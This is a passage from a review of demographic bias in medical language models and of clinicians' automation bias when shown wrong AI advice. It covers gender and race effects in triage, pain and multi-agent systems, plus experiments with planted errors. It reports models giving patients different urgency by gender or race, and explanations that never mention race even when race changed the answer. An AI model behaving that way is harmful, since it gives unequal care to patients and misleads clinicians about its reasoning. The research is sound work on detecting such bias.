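*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a review from the same group (Omar, Sorin and colleagues), reports that 22 of 24 studies found bias, including 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity. But its table lists two of those 11 studies as finding no significant bias. One, by Ito and colleagues, found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy across racial groups. The other, by Hanna and colleagues, found no significant difference in the tone of text that GPT-3.5 wrote about patients.

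Many of the 24 studies also had little to do with treatment. They looked at recommendation letters, for example, or at the adjectives that Spanish language models attach to men and women. The reviewers warn that researchers publish negative results less often, so a count of published studies probably overstates how common bias is.

### Changing a patient's gender at triage

Triage suits counterfactual tests because the answer is a single number. Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) turned records from a Boston emergency department into 9,346 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five LLMs then assigned a severity level to each case.

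The level changed in between 9.9% and 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. These figures can make a model look more biased than it is, because some changes favor women and others favor men. The direction of the changes matters more:

- With Gemini-3-Flash, the level changed in 11.7% of pairs, and the woman was the less urgent patient 1.34 times as often as the man. She was therefore less urgent in about 6.7% of all pairs and he was in 5.0%, a net disadvantage for women of 1.7 percentage points.
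- With Nemotron-3-Super, the level changed in 43.8% of pairs, but the man was the less urgent patient slightly more often. The net disadvantage was about 1.8 points, this time for men.
- With DeepSeek-V3.1, the woman was the less urgent patient 2.15 times as often as the man, the strongest tilt of the five.

The other two models treated women and men about equally. A hospital that switched models could therefore reverse the direction of the bias without noticing.

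Of the models tested, DeepSeek most consistently rated women as less urgent than otherwise identical men. Checking its accuracy by gender would not have revealed this, because its severity levels predicted hospital admission about equally well for men and women.

Gemini changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs, but in 0.5% after the researchers removed patients' names, ages and genders from the text. That was about as often as when they repeated an identical case. Its agreement with the hospital's triage fell by only about 2%. When asked to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with the hospital's triage, and four changed their answers more often when the patient's gender changed.

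### Pain, and the tests that found no difference

Race and gender have had less effect on AI recommendations for pain treatment in recent tests. In an early test called Q-Pain, GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment for different groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave Q-Pain's 50 cases and six new ones to 17 models in November 2026. Some models answered both with and without extended reasoning, which made 24 configurations. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes, with race and sex either stated or implied only by the patient's name.

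The LLMs did not rate pain lower for patients with names like Lakisha Washington than for those with names like Greg Baker. Testing names matters because developers train LLMs to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, so a model might treat "a Black woman" fairly but still be biased by a name. Of 1,386 comparisons with a white man, 25 were significant before correction for the number of comparisons, and none were significant after it. Chance alone could produce up to 69 significant results on average before correction. When the researchers corrected within each configuration instead, six differences remained, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for a Black patient.

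The results are strong evidence against a large bias in pain ratings. In Q-Pain's cases, the researchers could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. They would have detected a gap as large as the half-point one among trainees in Hoffman's study who held many false beliefs.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. In 68 of the 238 comparisons based on Q-Pain, the researchers could not rule out a difference of 5 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. A difference of that size is close to the estimated racial gap for appendicitis at Boston Children's Hospital. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid to at least 95% of the white men, which left little room for a difference to appear.

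In the experiment, one small model, Gemma, seemed to rate pain higher for every other group than for white men. Almost all of the difference came from cases in which the white man was named Greg Baker, and it nearly disappeared when he was named Todd Walsh. With only one name per group, the researchers might have mistaken a reaction to a name for a reaction to race, much as Schulman's result for Black women could have depended on two actresses.

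LLMs also change their answers when asked the same question again. One model changed its pain rating 35% of the time when the researchers did this. Changing the patient's identity usually altered an answer only slightly more often than repeating the question did. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same white man, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

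In a pilot version, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models repeated it every time. A model that copies a score adds no bias to it but also cannot correct a score that a nurse recorded too low.

The panel included new models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small and inexpensive, so the results may not apply to those companies' strongest systems.

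In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which patients use directly. The following month, a team at Mount Sinai published the product's first independent safety evaluation, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the system rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, with no significant effect of race or gender. But the test had only 960 answers and could not rule out differences by race or gender large enough to matter to patients, according to TechBriefly (2026).

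The description of the symptoms had a much larger effect. When it played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were about 12 times as high. If people play down women's symptoms more often than men's, a system like this could give women worse advice even without responding to gender.

### Race in teams of AI models

In some newer medical systems, several copies of an LLM, called agents, compare answers before the system gives advice. Developers hope that this discussion will correct mistakes by individual agents. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether it also corrects differences by race.

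The researchers took 120 real cases from the same Boston emergency department that *EQUITRIAGE* used and wrote five versions of each, which differed only in how they described the patient's race. Four described the patient as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth left race out. Each team had five agents running the same model. Each agent first chose a triage level and decided on tests, admission, pain relief and mental health referral independently. The agents then revised their answers over two rounds of discussion, and a final step combined the answers into one decision.

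The researchers linked the agents in four ways. In the first, every agent read all the others' answers. In the second, the agents formed a ring, and each read only its two neighbors' answers. In the third, they formed a chain, and each read only the previous agent's answer. In the fourth, one central agent exchanged answers with the other four. The researchers tested each arrangement with five models and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

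The patient's race affected the agents' answers even before they exchanged them. The table compares the median of the five agents' initial answers for the Black and white versions of the same case, with 1,440 comparisons per model. The last column gives the average gap between the two versions in the team's final decision, in triage levels, across the four ways of linking the agents.

| Model | Initial triage differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Final gap |
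|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039 to 0.061 |

In all 20 combinations, the team rated the Black version as more urgent on average. This fits what Omar and colleagues found in emergency cases, but it is the opposite of the usual fear that AI will give Black patients too little care. The smallest average gap is equivalent to moving about 2 in every 100 Black patients up one level, and the largest is equivalent to moving about 7.

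Some of the initial differences probably arose because LLMs give varying answers to the same question. But random variation alone would favor each version about equally often, and Llama favored the Black version 99 times and the white version 11 times. The consistency across the 20 combinations is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because all the combinations used the same 120 cases and each model appeared in four combinations. The researchers reported no statistical test of whether the gap would appear in other cases.

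One case shows how discussion can make an unequal decision look more certain. A 47-year-old man had a fever after a medical procedure and had previously had a sudden cardiac arrest. In the version that described him as white, all five agents chose level 3. In the version that described him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but the two who chose level 3 switched after reading the others' answers. Either final decision would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because the unequal decision looks like a neutral consensus.

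The paper also claims that every model had at least one arrangement in which discussion widened the gap. That claim is weaker, because most of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the final gap for one MedGemma team ranged from 0.042 to 0.075 across three runs of the same cases.

Accuracy was similar for the Black and white versions. For the 60 cases with a reference triage level, the average error of the teams' decisions differed by at most 0.044 levels between the two. But changing a few patients' triage by one level has little effect on the average error, so accuracy is a poor way to detect a bias of this size. Because the comparison used the same cases with different race labels, it also cannot show whether the models are equally accurate for real Black and white patients, whose symptoms and records may differ.

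More urgent triage for Black patients is not necessarily an error. Most of the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the reference level, so a more urgent rating for the Black version of a case was often closer to that level. The white patient with the same symptoms could then wait too long. Wang and colleagues also point out that unnecessarily urgent triage takes up staff and beds that other patients need.

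The models' explanations gave little sign that race had affected their answers. The researchers had two of the models explain every answer. They examined 1,983 explanations from runs in which the Black and white versions ended with different triage levels, and none mentioned race.

### Letting the agents see several versions

Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the gap at the final step, by instructing the model to ignore race or by removing race from the case text. Neither change moved the average gap by more than about 0.02 triage levels. The five agents had already assigned their levels before the final step, which mostly repeated them.

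Warning every agent about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the gap more than doubled on average, from 0.033 to 0.078. The models may have overcorrected when the warning drew attention to race, but the experiment did not test this.

The fix that worked gave each of the five agents a different version of the same patient's case. One agent read about a white patient, another about a Black patient, and so on. The agents then discussed the case, and the final step used the version that did not mention race. The team makes one decision for the patient, so the stated race cannot change it.

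To see whether discussion had brought the agents closer together, the researchers compared the final answers of the agent that had read the Black version and the agent that had read the white version. When every agent saw all the others' answers, the gap between these two was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the original teams' decisions. In the chain, the gap remained in two models and grew in three. Each agent in the chain could read only one other answer, so none saw answers to all five versions.

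A simpler change, having every agent read the version without race, also prevented the stated race from affecting the decision, and accuracy on these cases was about the same. Wang and colleagues argue that their method would be more useful when the rest of a record hints at a patient's race, since deleting one word would not remove those hints. They did not test this, and someone would also have to rewrite the hints to create a convincing second version of the patient.

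Hospitals can download all five models and run them on their own computers, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. No clinicians took part.

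## Experiments on clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

Clinicians usually make the final decision and can overrule an AI system's advice, but this protects patients only if they can tell good advice from bad. To test whether they can, researchers have shown clinicians wrong advice and measured how much it changes their decisions. Most of these experiments do not vary the patient's race or gender, so they measure automation bias separately from clinician bias.

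### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

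| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, resisted the AI's wrong suggestions best. They still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

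The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with no help. For example, if these radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer. Inexperienced radiologists differed most from the others when the suggested category was too high, an error more likely to cause unnecessary tests.

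The chest X-ray classifiers that underdiagnosed women and Black patients made the opposite mistake, reporting nothing when disease was present. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of this kind of error by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, who used a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Ten mammogram readers examined 60 cases without the AI system and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers the system had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

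Of the 14 cancers that the AI system missed, the median reader found ten without the system (71%) but only five or six with it (39%). Among the healthy women whom the system wrongly flagged, however, readers correctly cleared 39% with the system and 21% without it, perhaps because it scored each marked area and low scores reassured readers.

Another possibility is that readers had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, when all of them used the AI system. That would also produce fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. Eye-tracking gives some support to an effect of the system itself, since readers' eyes settled on the images of missed cancers slightly less often with its help (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it).

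### A system that was wrong for certain patients

A system that learns from biased labels will repeat the same mistake on the same kind of patient. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) simulated this in an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. They used each patient's history, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

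The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

"Biased" did not refer to race or gender here. It meant that the model was reliably wrong about one diagnosis for patients with a particular feature, whether or not they had the disease. University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registration, describes three versions, of which each clinician saw one:

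- The first rated heart failure as highly likely in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The second rated pneumonia as highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over.
- The third rated COPD as highly likely whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7% (Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023)).

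Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The FDA had encouraged developers to make a model's reasoning visible so that clinicians could check it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps for the model biased by age highlighted signs such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians who saw explanations from the biased models still scored 9.1 points below their unaided level. This was 2.3 points better than with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant, though the true improvement could be as large as 7 points.

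Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, that the team had meant the faults in the heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. Clinicians may not have known how to read a heatmap, or may have looked only at the prediction.

The biased models lowered accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have, because every biased model was designed to predict too much disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, describes the opposite danger, in which a model trained on biased labels underestimates women's risk of heart failure. The experiment did not test such a model, but its results make it plausible that clinicians would follow one. Clinicians might be more suspicious of advice that differed by gender than by weight, or they might share the model's assumption about women and see nothing wrong.

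### Physicians with training in AI

Training might help clinicians recognize bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received its suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

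Physicians who received unchanged AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions included planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was also correct less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These averages include the cases with sound suggestions. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in diagnostic reasoning scores in those cases was about twice the average, or 23 points before adjustment.

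The course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, and physicians without it might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without an LLM, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping the first group rather than bad ones misleading the second.

### Physicians who could see how their patients fared

Clinicians might discover that an AI system is unreliable by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians an unusually good opportunity to do this. Its two experiments included 223 people from an online survey platform who said they were doctors. Each treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. They read that an AI system had classified the patients by how sensitive they were to a new drug, with 30 labeled high and 30 labeled low. For each patient, they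 decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The labels made no difference to recovery rates. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answers were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

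| | Patients labeled high | Patients labeled low |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share who received it | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share who received it | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, following the labels made them look correct. If 89% of one group and 56% of the other receive a drug that works equally well in both, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second will recover. A physician who compares these recovery rates will conclude that the labels are right. To discover the mistake, the physician has to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

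In the first experiment, the physicians' rating of the drug was almost exactly right for patients labeled low and too high for everyone else. They still withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients labeled low.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the system could be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease or the drug. That is a good explanation for the physicians' early decisions, but a weaker one for their ratings after 60 patients. By then, the physicians in the second experiment had seen many patients recover without treatment, yet they still rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

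The problem may not be specific to AI. These experiments did not include a group of physicians who saw the same labels from another source, and the researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who were not told that the labels came from an AI system. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

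### Errors that continue without the AI

A faulty AI system may still influence its users after it is withdrawn. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked volunteers to perform a simulated diagnostic task, some with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. When those volunteers later judged cases alone, they made the same errors. This suggests that they had learned a wrong rule from the system, because they no longer had advice to follow.

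The volunteers were not clinicians, and the task was artificial. A cardiologist who already knows how heart attacks appear in women may be harder to mislead than a volunteer learning about an imaginary disease. But if clinicians do learn such errors, a hospital replacing a system that underrated women's risk would also have to retrain the people who had used it.

The evidence from practicing clinicians concerns a possible loss of skill. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centers introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. They may have come to depend on AI to point out growths, but differences between the patients in the two periods could also explain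 the fall.

### Errors that a working system made

Wrong advice that researchers invent may be easier or harder to detect than a real system's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used a working AI system trained to count cells in images of tumor tissue. The system was very accurate on about half of the experiment's images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some came from different collections than its training data.

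Twenty-eight pathology experts, nearly all of them physicians, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumor cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI system's estimates. The percentage matters because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too little tumor. The researchers used a threshold of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true value.

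In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts switched to the AI system's side of the threshold. In 29 of these, the switch corrected a mistake. In the other 38, the expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The paper's "7% automation bias rate" is these 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates. Wrong advice must have overturned more than 7% of the correct judgments it contradicted, because the 560 include many estimates for which the expert was already wrong or the AI system was right.

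Some of the 38 switches, however, might have happened without the AI's advice. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so an expert who first estimated 27% could easily say 24% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

An expert could also switch sides without accepting the system's answer, because the final estimates were, on average, about halfway between the expert's first estimate and the system's. An expert who first estimated 30% and then saw 16% might settle on 23%, which is below the threshold. Averaging two independent estimates is often a good strategy, and the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages with AI than without it. But averaging can still cause wrong decisions near a threshold.

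A clinician who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same conclusion independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) designed their experiment to measure how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only some.

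When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if it was hidden. Because doctors sometimes made the same error without seeing the suggestion, the 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the full 56%. The difference was not statistically significant.

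Despite those errors, the doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The doctors working alone could not look anything up, so the assistant probably helped more than it would in a clinic. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Experience, time pressure and trust

Experience usually makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice, but how much it helps varies. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were right 37 percentage points less often when the suggestion was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable 19 out of 30 times without AI and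 7 out of 30 times with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times either way.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast among 20 radiology residents. The residents read invented reports of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the patient's cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. A wrong estimate reduced early-stage residents' accuracy from 77% to 45%. For patients with cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents near the end of their training were right about 90% of the time in either case.

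These residents resisted wrong advice better than radiologists with 15 years of experience, perhaps because the tasks differed. The residents read written descriptions of scans, while Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. The wrong risk estimates shown to the residents differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and a high cancer risk beside a description of a clearly benign lump is obviously contradictory. All the senior residents had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so practice at the particular task may have mattered more than general experience.

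Time pressure had a mixed effect on the pathology experts. Rosbach and colleagues limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the timer and 19 times without it, but in those cases their final estimates were further from the truth with the timer (28 percentage points, compared with 19). They also moved slightly closer to the AI system's estimates when short of time. However, across all the timed images, their average error was smaller with AI than without it. A countdown is also a poor substitute for the pressure in a busy hospital, which comes from the number of patients and constant interruptions.

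Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI system, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. In the second case, confidence may have led to more reliance, or experts may have felt confident because their answers ended up close to the system's.

In Vinas's first experiment, physicians who thought the AI system unreliable followed its labels about as much as those who trusted it. Doubts about a specific piece of advice may matter more than general attitudes to AI. When the risk estimates were wrong, senior residents' median confidence in them fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

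A wrong suggestion should be more persuasive when it comes from a system that has usually been right. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions for this reason, but no group saw errors from the start, so their experiment does not show how much the good record mattered. The senior residents saw wrong estimates in half of their cases, which may have made them more cautious. To measure the effect of a system's record, researchers would need to randomly vary its earlier accuracy and then show everyone the same error.

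### From planted errors to harm per patient

Researchers plant many errors because an experiment with few errors would need a very large number of cases. The advice was wrong in 30% of the cases in the main part of Dratsch's experiment and in half of the cases given to one group in Pakistan. In Chen's experiment the errors were real, but the set of mammograms contained far more of them than a screening program would. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to an error. The harm per patient also depends on how often errors occur and how much the system helps when its advice is right.

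Based on Dratsch's figures, inexperienced radiologists would choose the correct category for about 62% of mammograms if 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If 3% were wrong, they would do so for about 78%, provided that they responded to each error in the same way. They might not, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, and could then miss a larger share of the errors that do occur.

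Large trials directly measure the overall effect of AI support. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Sánchez reports, doctors found cancer between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women whose mammograms had AI-supported reading, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading. These cancers include those that the readers overlooked. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed no sign that automation bias had increased missed cancers overall. Readers may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not mark them, while finding others with its help.

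An overall benefit can also hide harm to a minority of patients. In Jabbour's experiment, the accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Suppose a hospital's system had the accurate model's effect for 90% of patients and the biased models' effect for the other 10%. Average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, and the hospital might judge the system a success. The average would fall below the clinicians' unaided level only if the system were biased against more than about a fifth of patients.

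## When two sources of error add up, cancel or reinforce each other

An AI system that misses more disease in one group of patients may or may not widen the gap in care, depending partly on whether clinicians miss the same patients and what they do when they disagree with the system. A small model illustrates how these factors combine. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates for any hospital.

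### A formula for the assisted miss rate

Take a group of patients who all have the same disease. Working alone, clinicians would miss a share *h* of them and the AI system would miss a share *a*. Both would miss a share *q*. When clinicians see the AI's advice, three kinds of patient can still go undiagnosed:

- Patients whom both would miss (*q*). The advice agrees with the clinician's mistake, so nothing prompts a second look.
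- Patients whom only the AI would miss (*a* − *q*). Wrong advice overturns the clinician's correct judgement with probability *c*, which adds (*a* − *q*) × *c*.
- Patients whom only the clinician would miss (*h* − *q*). Correct advice repairs the mistake with probability *s*. Otherwise the patient stays undiagnosed, which adds (*h* − *q*) × (1 − *s*).

The assisted miss rate, *m*, is the sum of the three:

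*m* = *q* + (*a* − *q*) × *c* + (*h* − *q*) × (1 − *s*)

The formula ignores false alarms and assumes that clinicians who are right stay right when the AI agrees with them. In the examples below, *c* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.5 unless stated otherwise, so clinicians give way to wrong advice 30% of the time and accept half of the correct advice they need. The experiments with planted errors suggest that *c* is well above zero, though it varies with the task and the clinician.

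In group A, clinicians working without the AI miss 20% of patients, the AI misses 10%, and both miss 2%. Out of 1,000 patients, both miss 20. The AI misses another 80 whom clinicians would diagnose on their own, and its advice misleads clinicians about 24 of them. Clinicians on their own miss another 180 whom the AI identifies, and its correct advice leads them to diagnose 90 of these. That leaves 20 + 24 + 90 = 134 patients undiagnosed, or 13.4%.

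In group B, clinicians alone miss 30%. The table shows that group's miss rate with different kinds of AI advice, always compared with group A's 13.4%. The first row compares the two groups without AI.

| Advice for group B | AI misses | Both miss | Assisted miss rate | Gap with group A | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in either group | – | – | 30.0% | 10.0 points | 1.50 |
| Less accurate AI, independent errors | 20% | 6% | 22.2% | 8.8 points | 1.66 |
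| Less accurate AI, correlated errors | 20% | 18% | 24.6% | 11.2 points | 1.84 |
| AI as accurate as for group A | 10% | 3% | 18.6% | 5.2 points | 1.39 |
| Same, but correct advice accepted less often (*s* = 0.2) | 10% | 3% | 26.7% | 13.3 points | 1.99 |

Group B does better with AI than without it in every row, even where the gap grows.

In the second row, the gap in missed diagnoses shrinks while the ratio rises. AI advice prevents 78 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients in group B and 66 in group A, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 8.8. The ratio rises because the advice prevents a third of group A's original misses but only about a quarter of group B's. If one counts correct diagnoses instead, the relative gap shrinks, because group B's chance of a correct diagnosis rises from 87.5% of group A's to 89.8%. Publishing each group's miss rate lets readers calculate whichever comparison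 they need.

An AI that is equally accurate for both groups halves the gap but does not close it, because clinicians still reject half of the correct advice they need and made more mistakes in group B to begin with. Even a perfect AI would leave 10% of group A and 15% of group B undiagnosed. The AI would have to favor group B for the two biases to cancel, and at these acceptance rates even that would not be enough. If it missed no one in group B and 10% of group A, the assisted miss rates would still be 15% for group B and 13.4% for group A.

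### Errors on the same patients

The second and third rows of the table differ only in overlap. The clinicians' accuracy and the AI's accuracy are the same in both rows, but the gap shrinks in one and grows in the other. Each extra patient whom both miss replaces one whom only the AI missed and one whom only the clinician missed. This adds one undiagnosed patient and removes an average of 0.3 and 0.5, respectively, for a net increase of 0.2. In general, each extra shared miss adds *s* − *c* undiagnosed patients on average. Overlap would make no difference if clinicians accepted wrong advice as readily as correct advice. It does most harm when they are good at telling the two apart, because an independent second opinion is then most useful.

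In measurements so far, physicians' and LLMs' errors overlap somewhat, but far less than in the correlated case. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five LLMs on 2,133 written cases. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their list 49% of the time overall, and 62% to 70% of the time on cases that an LLM missed, depending on the LLM. Physicians and the most accurate LLM both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the roughly 17% expected if their errors were independent.

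Mammograms show a similar pattern. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), radiologists reviewed earlier scans of women with breast cancer. In about a quarter of the cases, a cancer had been visible but both original readers had missed it. Two AI models detected most of these missed cancers (83% and 80%), but a smaller share than of the cancers the screening program had caught (90% and 87%).

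A clinician and an AI will probably err on some of the same cases even when they have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 software engineering experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

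AI and physician errors may therefore overlap more as AI systems improve and their remaining mistakes are increasingly on the hardest cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all gave the wrong leading diagnosis in only eight of 150 cases, and every physician was also wrong in seven of those eight. Eight cases are too few to establish a trend, and some of the reference answers may be debatable.

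None of these comparisons shows whether the overlap is larger for some groups of patients. Zöller and colleagues did not design theirs to study fairness. Label bias could plausibly produce the high overlap in group B, but nobody has measured it in a hospital.

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that could do so. Clinicians record a diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer, the AI diagnoses the same patients, and reviewers count the cases that both got right, only one got right, or both got wrong. In the paper's worked example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% and the AI on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many.

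Such an audit needs many cases. The paper suggests rejecting an AI system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence, and requires enough data to be confident of the answer. At the example's error rates, a system with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Auditing each racial group separately would require that many cases from every group. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these counts for an LLM on its own patients, even for all patients combined.

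The overlap can also change when clinicians and AI work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis by Everett and colleagues of 58 cases from a randomized trial. The AI repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. An audit that collects the clinician's and the AI's answers separately would miss this effect.

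### Counting the same evidence twice

A shared mistake can do more harm than the formula predicts, because agreement makes people more confident. In the earlier example of the woman with chest pain, the physician and the AI both relied on the nurse's summary. Suppose the physician starts with a 20% estimate of heart disease, and the summary makes her symptoms sound mild enough to halve the odds, which lowers the estimate to 11%. The AI uses the same summary and outputs a low risk. A physician who treats this as a separate finding will halve the odds again and lower the estimate to 6%. If the physician orders a troponin test only above 10%, the AI's agreement keeps the woman from being tested, even though it added no information.

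Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyze this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, in a mathematical model. The effect of AI advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- When little of it is shared, advice helps even people who make this mistake.
- When more of it is shared, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them.
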